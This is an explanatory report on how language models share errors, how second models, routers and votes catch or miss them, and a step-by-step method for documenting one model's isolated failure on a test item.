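Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern in the 24 models' results followed the letter of the correct answer. When a question's correct answer moved to a new letter, its results resembled those of other questions with that letter and hardly resembled its own earlier results. This apparent gap in knowledge came from the habit of one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and removing that model from the group brought the pattern within the range that ability alone could explain.

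A model that always answers A will fail a question with the answer C on all ten runs and pass a question with the answer A just as reliably. The second case also affects Fowler and colleagues' results. With 21 models and four options, one model may pick the right letter every time out of habit, and the correction for luck wouldn't remove that success because it is repeatable.

Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model answers correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference will do this at most once in 256 tries on average. For a suspected blind spot, the evaluator needs to see the model fail wherever the correct option appears. One run in each position isn't enough, because a model that guesses at random would fail all four 32% of the time. Three runs in each position lower this to about 3%.

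The models in this experiment were small and had to answer without reasoning first, so current frontier models probably have a weaker tendency to favor particular answer letters. But in Ding's results, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers often changed when the options were reordered, which suggests that the check is still worth making.

After the rotation, only a faint pattern remained in the 24 models' results. Ali traced it mainly to two pairs of near-identical models (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). The models in each pair tended to fail the same questions. If an evaluator compares a suspect model with both models from such a pair, their agreement provides little more evidence than one model's result.

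## How far models share errors, and whether a second model catches them

The easiest outside check on a doubtful answer is to ask a different model. How much this helps depends on how often the second model makes the same mistake, and published studies seem to disagree about that. Some conclude that models make different mistakes, so a second model can catch the first one's errors, while others conclude that models make the same mistakes, so a second opinion adds little. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies calculate their percentages from different totals.

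### One pair of models, several percentages

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 items, and each fails 20. They have 10 failed items in common, and on 6 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Agreement when at least one is wrong | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Share of A's wrong answers that B repeats | 6 of 20 | 30% |
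| Share of the items A fails that B solves | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Agreement on all items | 76 of 100 | 76% |

The 60% leaves out the ten items that A fails and B solves, where a user of A most needs B, so on its own it makes the two models look too much alike. The 76% is high mainly because both models are right on 70 items.

Both conclusions are partly true. If the two models' failures were unrelated, B would fail 20% of the items that A fails, the same as its overall failure rate. It fails 50% of them, so the failures tend to coincide, but B solves the other half. For someone who suspects an isolated failure in A, the useful percentages are those calculated out of A's 20 failures.

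### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

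The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, the gap is large, and nearly every pair of models was above the baseline.

The overlap in the same data looks smaller when measured across all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On those questions, a typical pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer only about 24% of the time on either leaderboard. A difference in which questions were counted probably also explains why Tan and colleagues first put the overlap in self-consistent errors as low as 9.6%.

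Kim and colleagues then examined what makes two models agree on wrong answers. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM when the models came from the same company. It was about 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 14 points higher on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than a user would expect. In one extreme case on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

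Faulty answer keys could account for part of the accuracy effect, because two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they picked an option without reasoning first.

Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar measure that, according to Kim and colleagues, also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. Under this measure, two models that narrowly prefer different options count as more alike than two that are each certain of a different option. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

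Neither leaderboard shows whether a model would repeat its error on another run. Ding compared majority answers over repeated runs, using GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When the majority answers of GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they matched in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. Chance would produce a match in 27% to 38% of cases, given how often each model picked each letter. Models from different companies can therefore share errors that persist across runs, although the numbers are small and the Opus result could be luck. On one of the six questions that all four models failed, every model answered D but the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

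### Item counts from 2026

More recent tests report which items each model solved. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from a website where hobbyists write puzzles for each other. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the 193 puzzles that every model completed without a technical error, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that model failures are strongly correlated.

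KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reaches the opposite conclusion from 223 professional tasks in fields such as finance and strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61, GPT-5.4 passed 47, and both passed 26. But that overlap is about twice the 13 or so tasks expected if their successes were unrelated (61 × 47 / 223).

The two tests show the same pattern when the figures are calculated the same way:

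| First model, then second model | Second model's success rate on all items | Its success rate on items the first model failed |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B (worked example) | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, then Claude Opus 5.5 (Puzzling-Bench) | 72% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.4 (KWBench) | 21% | 13% |

In each case the second model does worse than usual on the items the first one failed, but it still solves some of them. The overlap on KWBench looks small mostly because both models fail most of the tasks.

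#### What one run can't show

Puzzling-Bench used one run per puzzle for its main results. Sharma and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 a second time, and about 210 puzzles had the same prompt in both runs. Each model solved roughly 9 to 13 of these puzzles only on the second run, and about as many only on the first. Opus 5.5 solved 12 of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 had failed. Since running GPT-6.1 again solved about as many failed puzzles as switching to Opus 5.5, these 12 are weak evidence that GPT-6.1 consistently fails puzzles that Opus 5.5 can solve.

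KWBench doesn't state how many runs it used. Noise lowers the overlap between the tasks two models pass, but KWBench argues that noise would raise it and so can't explain the low overlap it found. If two identical models each had a 50% chance of passing each of the same 100 tasks, and no chance of passing any others, each would pass about 50, with about 25 in common. This is close to KWBench's result, in which the two models passed 61 and 47 tasks, with 26 in common.

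On KWBench and a test of web search, many of the solved items were solved by only one model. The top eight models on KWBench passed 113 tasks between them, and 44 of those were each passed by only one model. In *HYPERBROWSECOMP*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models 423 very hard questions in 13 languages, once each, and let them search the web with their developers' own tools. The models solved 179 between them, and 49 of those were each solved by only one model. Some of these differences come from the search tool, not the model. When Aji and colleagues switched to an outside search service, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 81 correct answers to 113, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 134 to 94.

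Any isolated failures would be among the items that all models but one solve, and on KWBench there were only five of those.

#### Both conclusions from the same answers

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 four-option questions, which each model answered once at temperature 0. All the models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, and they split on the other 205. Manrique and colleagues take this split as a sign that most failures are specific to individual models. But they also report that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and they describe the errors as shared misconceptions.

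The first finding is about which items a model fails, and the second is about which wrong answer it gives. Models can fail different items and still choose the same tempting option whenever they fail the same item.

Each finding is also weaker than it seems. The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, so differences in ability alone would make some models fail many questions that others get right. Manrique and colleagues found that the stronger models did better in most areas of law, and they saw little sign of specialization. The 87% may be inflated in the same way as the *ADAGE* figures. The most popular wrong option gets a large share of the wrong answers even by chance, and it gets all of them when only one model fails.

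### The second model as a checker

People also use a second model to judge an answer instead of producing one. The danger is that both models accept the same false statement, because then nothing alerts the user. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, the share that both accept is

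FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. The second term is the extra overlap that arises because models tend to err on the same claims. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models err on exactly the same claims. The square roots are the standard deviations of each model's errors, and multiplying ρ by them converts it into a share of claims.

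In the worked example, A and B each fail 20% of the items, and ρ is 0.375. The first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the second is 0.375 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6%. They add up to the 10% of items that both models fail. For true-or-false claims, two wrong verdicts are always the same, so a user who compares the answers would notice none of these shared failures. When many wrong answers are possible, some of the errors differ. A and B give different wrong answers on 4 of their 10 shared failures, and the user would notice those 4.

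#### Why a different model family helps so little

Using a model from another family should lower ρ, and Gorbett and colleagues found that it does. They compared 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. For the comparison between families, they trained probes on each model's hidden states to detect whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

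The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models have an error rate of 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A less similar checker can therefore be worse if it makes more errors. In this study, two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which offset some of the benefit of mixing families. When Gorbett and colleagues left out those two models, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other.

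Individual pairs differed far more than that, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Testing particular pairs on questions like one's own is therefore a better way to choose a checker than relying on the company name. The results may not carry over to two reasoning models that write out their answers, because the probes read hidden states and the researchers turned reasoning off.

On average, disagreement between the two probes in a pair exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Both probes made the other 60%.

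Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't expose an error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as would happen with a firmly held misconception.

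Shared errors also distort test results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers in place of the answer key. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models when they were right and the grading model was wrong.

### The limit on choosing among models

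With several models available, a user can take a majority vote of their answers or use a *router*, a program that picks a model for each question. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method of choosing among the models' answers fails on items they all get wrong. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the *co-failure rate*, the share of such items. This limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the others.

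Chen measured the co-failure rate, β, on MATH-500 with 67 models from 21 developers. All the models failed the same 17 of the 330 problems with complete results, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%) and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which leaves an oracle gap of 11.2 points.

The true co-failure rate may be lower. A top score of 83.6% is surprisingly low for this benchmark, since the much smaller Qwen3 models in Althoubi's experiment got about 96% right with reasoning on. Chen's automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers, and a problem counts as a failure for all 67 models if the grader can't recognise the right answer or the answer key is wrong. The same doubt applies to Puzzling-Bench, where 17 of the 193 puzzles (8.8%) stumped all nine models. One of its authors estimates that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer,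 but the key lists only one.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine the co-failure rate, so it has to be measured directly. Suppose three models attempt four items, each model fails two, and each pair has exactly one failed item in common. The co-failure rate is 25% if all three pairs share the same item, but zero if each pair shares a different one, because then every item is solved by at least one model. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3%, less than half the rate Chen observed.

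#### Lucky guesses raise the ceiling

Multiple-choice questions make combinations of models look more promising than they are, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model nearly always picks the right letter. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, and at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, 10 of 79 questions got no correct answer from any model.

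The Colombian law test illustrates the same problem. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7% (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues interpret the 98.4% as knowledge that the group has but can't use.

#### Why a router rarely knows which model to pick

A router has to choose a model before it sees any answers. Chen tested four routers with 15 models on a fairly easy mix of 480 questions. The best single model got 92.3% right, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the questions gained about a tenth of that difference, which could be chance. Two more elaborate classifiers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, and sent every question to the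 model with the best overall score. More training data might help the classifiers, but Chen's explanation is that a question's wording carries little information about which strong model will be right when they disagree.

Isolated failures are the worst case for a router because it learns from each model's record on similar questions, and a model with an isolated failure usually solves those. The better the router has learned that record, the more confidently it will send the item to the model that fails it. Results on the item itself would help, but anyone who has those and a correct answer key already has the answer.

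A router can also run a first model several times and pass the question to a stronger model if the answers differ. Ding simulated this with the GPT-4.1 family. At best, the router got 36% of the questions right, while GPT-4.1 mini, the middle model, got 40% on its own. The router sent the inconsistent cases to the full-size GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than mini. An isolated failure in which the first model gives the same wrong answer every time wouldn't trigger the switch.

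#### Voting across models

A vote across models works badly when their abilities differ, because the weaker ones can outvote the best. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower than the group's best member on the easy questions and 10 points lower on a harder set. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, but the vote also included two models that were right less than 60% of the time.

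Voting seems to work better among models of similar strength. On the harder set, three different models beat three runs of the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Adding many more models may help little because their errors overlap. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's (2026) finding that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

A majority vote among three models works well when only one of them keeps failing a problem. Suppose that model A always fails an item, and that B and C each solve it 80% of the time, independently. B and C will both be right, and outvote A, 64% of the time. But they will also outvote A when they share an error that A avoids.

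### What a disagreement can settle

When one model keeps getting a problem wrong that others solve, running a second model is much more likely to reveal the error than running the first one again. If the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, rerunning it gives no sign of a mistake. A comparable model that solves the problem on 80% of its runs will give a different answer at least 80% of the time.

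In the worked example, A and B disagree on 24 of the 100 items. These include 14 of A's 20 errors, so a disagreement is a good reason to check the answer. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, since only 8% of the shared answers (6 of 76) are wrong, compared with 20% of A's answers overall. But a disagreement doesn't show which model is right. A is right on 10 of the 24 items, B on another 10, and neither on the remaining 4.

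Knowing which model is stronger doesn't help a user catch that model's errors. On 33 Puzzling-Bench puzzles, only one of GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 was right, and on 21 of those it was GPT-6.1. A user who always sided with GPT-6.1 would be right on most of these puzzles, but would end up with exactly the answers GPT-6.1 gave, including any isolated failures.

Running both models again may not help either, because each may repeat its answer. As with a self-check, settling the disagreement takes outside evidence, such as an answer from a person who can solve the item. People and models missed different questions in one small comparison, in which Aji and colleagues had native speakers attempt 30 of their search questions without help from AI. The speakers solved 7 of the 17 that Gemini 3.7 Flash got wrong. The median attempt took 55 minutes. At that pace, few users could check every answer. Checking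 only the disagreements between A and B would reduce the work from 100 items to 24, but it would miss the six errors that the models share.

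## How to describe an isolated failure in an evaluation

An evaluator who finds an apparent isolated failure has to show that it is real and then describe it without claiming more than the evidence supports. The nine steps below start with checking the answer key, because a wrong key would make the later steps pointless.

The steps use an invented example, and all its counts are made up. Models P, Q, R and S have similar scores on a geometry test. A user notices that P gets this problem wrong: "Someone folds a 12 by 16 cm sheet of paper so that one corner lands on the opposite corner. How long is the crease?" P answers 20 cm three times in a row. A current frontier model would probably solve this problem.

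The right answer is 15 cm. Every point on the crease is equally far from the two corners that meet, so the crease lies on the perpendicular bisector of the line between them. If those corners are at (0, 0) and (16, 12), the bisector crosses the edges of the sheet at (12.5, 0) and (3.5, 12), which are √(9² + 12²) = 15 cm apart. P's answer of 20 cm is the length of the sheet's diagonal.

### 1. Check the answer key and the grader

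Items that models fail are often faulty. *MMGist* (2026) gave 12 models 23,250 questions about images. All 12 failed the same 695 questions, and manual checks found defects in 27.8% of those. Land found items where every model disagreed with the answer key because the key was wrong. One key listed a one-sentence summary of a snail recipe as better than the full recipe.

When only one model fails a problem, the answer key may still be wrong, even though the other models' answers match it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that six Qwen3 models attempted 20 times each. If d(n) is the number of divisors of n, the problem asks for d(d(11) × d(20)), which is d(2 × 6) = d(12) = 6. The problem writes d as a box, and the program that extracted the key mistook a boxed 12 in the official solution for the final answer. Qwen3-32B answered 6 on all 20 runs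 and got no credit. The other five models each got credit on at least 17 runs for stopping one step early, at 12. The scores therefore look like an isolated failure by Qwen3-32B, one of the two strongest models, although it was the only one to solve the problem.

In the invented case, two people solve the folding problem without seeing the answer key, and both get 15. The evaluator reads P's three responses to confirm that they end in 20 and checks that the grader accepts "15", "15.0" and "15 cm".

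### 2. Fix the snapshot, settings and tools

The evaluator records the model snapshot, effort setting, output limit, system prompt, tools and dates, because any of these can change the result. For example, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, but only with a special test setup.

It also matters whether the question reached the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes an app, InterviewMate, that gave a wrong, stored answer to the car wash question. A bug in its text matching treated "should i walk or drive" as nearly identical to "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters. The stored answer was therefore not evidence about the language model behind the app. After the developer fixed the bug, the model did give the wrong answer, "walk", but the app's system prompt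 was longer than in an earlier test that the model had answered correctly.

The evaluator of P therefore sends the problem directly to the developer's API, with high effort, a limit of 40,000 tokens, no system prompt and no tools.

### 3. Repeat the item on fresh runs

The evaluator leaves out the three failures that drew attention to the problem and runs the problem 30 more times over three days, in a new session each time. P gets it wrong in 29 runs and right in one, and none of the responses is blank. By the usual one-sided 95% bound, P's true success rate could be as high as 15%.

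### 4. Run comparable models equally often

The evaluator should choose the other models by their overall scores before seeing how they do on this item, to avoid keeping only those that solve it. The evaluator should also run each model the same number of times, because more runs give a model more chances to succeed. A model that solves an item 10% of the time has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three runs and a 96% chance in 30.

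Under the same settings as P, model Q solves the folding problem in 27 of 30 runs, R in 30 and S in 24.

A difference this large is worth investigating. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well or badly on the same experiments. It recommends following up on the experiments where the two models differ.

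### 5. Reword the item and change its numbers

A failure may depend on the exact wording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with random sampling turned off. The models often answered one paraphrase of a question correctly and another incorrectly.

With multiple-choice items, the evaluator also has to vary the position of the correct option. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test settings affect leaderboards, used 679 questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA. In its reference order, the first option was correct for every question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The study also tried five other orders.

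P solves two rewordings of the folding problem in one of 20 runs, and three versions with other sheet sizes in two of 30. The other three models solve these five versions in 132 of 150 runs. P's failure therefore doesn't depend on one phrase or on the numbers 12 and 16.

### 6. Find where the failure begins and ends

Next, the evaluator tries problems that each differ from the original in one respect.

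| Problem | P (of 10 runs) | Q, R and S together (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the sheet along its diagonal and find the crease | 10 | 30 |
| Fold a corner onto the midpoint of the opposite long side | 9 | 28 |
| Find the part of the diagonal's perpendicular bisector that lies inside the rectangle | 10 | 29 |
| Fold a square sheet so that opposite corners meet | 10 | 30 |
| Fold a sheet shaped like a long parallelogram so that opposite corners meet | 1 | 25 |

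P solved the third problem, which is the original one without the paper, so it can do the necessary calculation. It fails when a problem describes opposite corners meeting, even if the shape isn't a rectangle.

A correct answer for the square is not evidence that the model can work out the crease length. Folding a square this way puts the crease along its other diagonal, so a model that always answers with the length of the diagonal gets the square right.

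So the original problem belongs to a small family of problems that P fails. The failure is still isolated among folding problems, but the evaluator should describe the family as well as the original problem.

### 7. Record the commonest wrong answer

P's 29 wrong answers were 20 (26 times), 12 (twice) and 16 (once). The most common wrong answer makes up 90% of these, and the collision index is (26 × 25 + 2 × 1) / (29 × 28), or about 0.80.

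In 25 of the 28 failed runs on the resized versions, P gave the diagonal of the new sheet, so it was repeating a method. If it had kept answering 20 whatever the size of the sheet, a memorised answer would be the more likely explanation for the failure.

### 8. Compare the reasoning of the failed runs

Two readers look for the first wrong step in each failed run, with the final answers hidden so that matching answers don't influence them. In 22 of the 26 runs that gave the answer 20, both readers pick the sentence where the model places the crease along the diagonal. The other four runs show too little working to identify the first wrong step.

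A model's written reasoning may not show the real cause of its failure, so the evaluator tests the suspected cause by adding a sentence to the problem: "The crease does not run along the diagonal." P then solves the problem in nine of ten runs. When the added sentence is about the colour of the paper instead, P solves it in none of ten runs, so extra text alone doesn't help.

More than one such change is worth trying. In Jo's experiment with the car wash question, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 details of the user's car and where it was parked raised the pass rate only from 0% to 30%. Making the model set out the situation and task first worked much better. An evaluator who had tried only the extra details might have concluded that missing context wasn't the main problem, but would not have known what was.

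### 9. Try three kinds of self-check

The entry should tell users which checks would catch the error. The evaluator runs each check on 20 of P's wrong answers to the folding problem and on 20 right answers. The right answers are needed because a check that rejects everything would catch every error and still be useless. They come from P's answers to other folding problems, since P has almost no right answers to this one.

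| Check | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Right answers made wrong (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Same session: "Check your answer" | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh session, given the problem and the answer | 3 | 1 |
| Fresh session, with a program that calculates where a given crease would move the corner | 17 | 0 |

If P enters the diagonal as the crease, the program reports that the corner hasn't reached the opposite corner. If P wrote its own program, that program might calculate the diagonal again.

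### The finished entry

The invented case ends in this entry:

> Model P (snapshot of 1 October 2026; high effort, 40,000-token limit, no system prompt, no tools) failed this item in 29 of 30 runs on 9–11 November 2026. In 26 of those runs it answered 20, the length of the diagonal. Under the same settings, Q, R and S solved the item in 27, 30 and 24 of 30 runs. P also failed 47 of 50 runs on five reworded or resized versions, and nine of ten on a parallelogram. It solved three related problems in 29 of 30 runs. When asked to check its answer, P corrected one of 20 errors in the same session and three of 20 in a new one. A geometry program corrected 17 of 20. Two people confirmed the answer key. We chose this item because P had already failed it three times, and the counts exclude those runs.

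Without the last sentence, a reader would assume that the item came from an ordinary test. The evaluator should also publish the exact prompt and every response, so others can check the grading for mistakes.

The same evidence supports some ways of describing the failure and not others.

| Supported | Not supported | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "P fails this item in 29 of 30 runs under these settings" | "P can't solve this item" | It solved the item once, and other settings might help |
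| "P usually fails when opposite corners meet and the crease isn't a diagonal" | "P cannot do geometry" | P's geometry score is similar to its peers' |
| "Q, R and S solved this item in 81 of 90 runs" | "Q, R and S are better than P at folding problems" | The evaluator chose the item because P had failed it |
| "A later snapshot solved this item in 30 of 30 runs" | "The developer has fixed the problem" | The later snapshot may still fail the other versions |

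### How current evaluations treat consistency

Some recent benchmarks report whether a model succeeds every time as well as how often it succeeds on average. They use two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are right. If a model solves an item with probability p, and its runs are independent, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

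For p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. The gap can also be large for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^3, 78.8%, on the 17 engineering tasks that Hamdi and colleagues used.

#### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, a team at Google, apply this idea to easy questions. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One family asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model answers each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right. The models had no system prompt, web search or code.

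The five best of the 18 models got at least 96% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% under the 16-answer rule. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the rule. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% under the rule, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that the team estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families of prompts, which is sensible because four related prompts aren't four independent tests.

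The fall from 97.8% to 92.4% is smaller than it would be if Astra's errors were scattered evenly, because Astra would then get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, but the two scores don't show how they are distributed within those families. Astra might fail every run on about a dozen prompts across ten families, or about 30% of its runs on every prompt in ten families. Both patterns fit the scores equally well, but only the dozen prompts in the first could be isolated failures.

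The five best models also scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. That doesn't rule out isolated failures if a model can get credit for a family by solving one prompt while failing another every time. To find them, an evaluator needs the results for each prompt as well as the family scores.

At least three of four human raters solved each original question, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. A person might also fail the 16-answer rule on many families.

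#### Where models begin to solve an item

Hu and colleagues propose a method, BSDProbe, for searching a whole benchmark for odd items. It runs six models 20 times each on every item and orders the models from weakest to strongest by their accuracy on the benchmark. On a well-behaved item, the share of correct runs rises from the weaker models to the stronger ones. The *capability boundary* is the part of the ordering where this share rises.

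Suppose that the six models, from weakest to strongest, solve an item in 0, 2, 4, 18, 20 and 20 of 20 runs. If the models are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the share of correct runs reaches half of its total rise at 0.49, between the third and fourth models. This is the item's *boundary position*. The *boundary width* is the distance over which the share climbs from a quarter to three quarters of its total rise, here 0.14. A narrow boundary means that the item separates models sharply at one level of strength.

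An isolated failure by a strong model breaks the pattern. To detect this, the method first finds the closest sequence that never falls, by averaging neighbouring results wherever a stronger model does worse than a weaker one. It then measures how badly the real results fit that sequence:

D = 2T × Σ [c(i) log(c(i)/f(i)) + (1 − c(i)) log((1 − c(i))/(1 − f(i)))],

where T is the number of runs per model, c(i) is model i's share of correct runs and f(i) is the fitted share. Terms with a factor of 0 count as 0.

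On the divisor problem with the wrong key, the shares were 0.85, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The fitted sequence is 0.77 for the first five models and 1 for the last, so D is about 91. The researchers simulated tests in which a stronger model never had a lower chance of success than a weaker one. A D this large didn't occur in 200,000 simulations for any of the patterns they tried.

The method flags an item for review if such a poor fit would occur by chance at most about 5% of the time. It flagged 4% to 8% of MATH items, depending on the set of models, and 48% to 58% of GPQA items. The flags don't identify the cause. Hu and colleagues list faulty items, scoring mistakes and model specialization as possibilities. The examples they present turned out to be faults in the item, the answer key or the scoring, but they chose those examples as illustrations, so the share of flags that are real failures by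 one model is unknown.

The method also misses some isolated failures. If the weakest of the six models is the only one to fail an item, results never drop from a weaker model to a stronger one, so D is 0. The comparison therefore has to include models weaker than the suspect one. Even then, six models is a small set. With only three of them and still 20 runs each, the decision whether to flag an item stayed the same for only 66% to 95% of items, depending on the benchmark and the models kept. With all six models but five runs each, it stayed the same for 65% to 94%. All these Qwen3 results come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and with reasoning turned off.

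### Objections to reporting single items

An evaluator can make a claim about one item without testing others. Thirty runs measure P's success rate on the folding problem, and someone who needs to solve such problems can use the result. But the result is only anecdotal evidence of P's general ability, or of how many other items P fails in the same way. To find out how common isolated failures are, an evaluator would have to run every item in a test repeatedly on several models and count the failures that meet all four conditions.

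Once an item is published, the question and its answer may enter the training data of later models, which then solve that item without getting better at similar ones. A developer might also correct only the answer that attracted attention. The remedy is to publish the original and keep some variants private. If a later snapshot of P solves the published problem in 30 of 30 runs but gets only four right answers in 50 runs on private versions, the developer has patched the item without fixing the weakness. If the private versions improve just as much, a more general repair is likely.

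Kelly and colleagues publish 112 of their prompts, a stratified sample that reflects the mix of the whole set, and keep the other 432 private. If a future model gains far more on the public prompts than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones. But outsiders can't check the private prompts for ambiguity or faulty answer keys. An evaluator could let an independent reviewer see them, or publish them once the snapshot is no longer in use.

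The most serious objection is that choosing items because one model fails them makes that model look worse than other models. Suppose models A and B each have 20 blind spots among 1,000 items, with none in common. An evaluator who collects only the items A fails will find A's 20 blind spots and none of B's. On those 20 items, A scores 0% and B may score 100%, although the two models are equally good overall. Rerunning the models doesn't correct this, because A's failures aren't due to chance.

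*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a related effect on questions from a judicial examination. The researchers used one model to filter out questions that could be answered from the options alone, and kept 67.8% of the set. Shown only the options, that model got 20.4% of the remaining questions right, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% right. The filter had removed the questions that the first model could guess, but that model's low score was little indication of how another model would do.

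Using several models to choose the items reduces the bias. *ARCH-B* (2026) gave 2,200 candidate questions to four models from different companies, then sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two of the models solved. But those four models may still be at a disadvantage compared with any model not used in the selection.

Kelly and colleagues used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI to choose questions. A question qualified if any of the five got it wrong, so questions that are hard for Google's or Anthropic's models had twice as many chances to qualify as questions that are hard for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models then ranked first and second for single answers. The choice of models may have had little effect on the ranking, since the leading models are newer than those five and the weaker ones among the five probably made many of the errors. Comparing the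 rankings on the questions that each of the five failed would show whether the choice matters.

When comparing models, it is better to choose the items without looking at any of the models' results on them. An evaluator who wants to find failures can search for each model's failures with the same number of runs on the same items, and report all the totals. In the example of A and B, this search would find 20 blind spots in each model.
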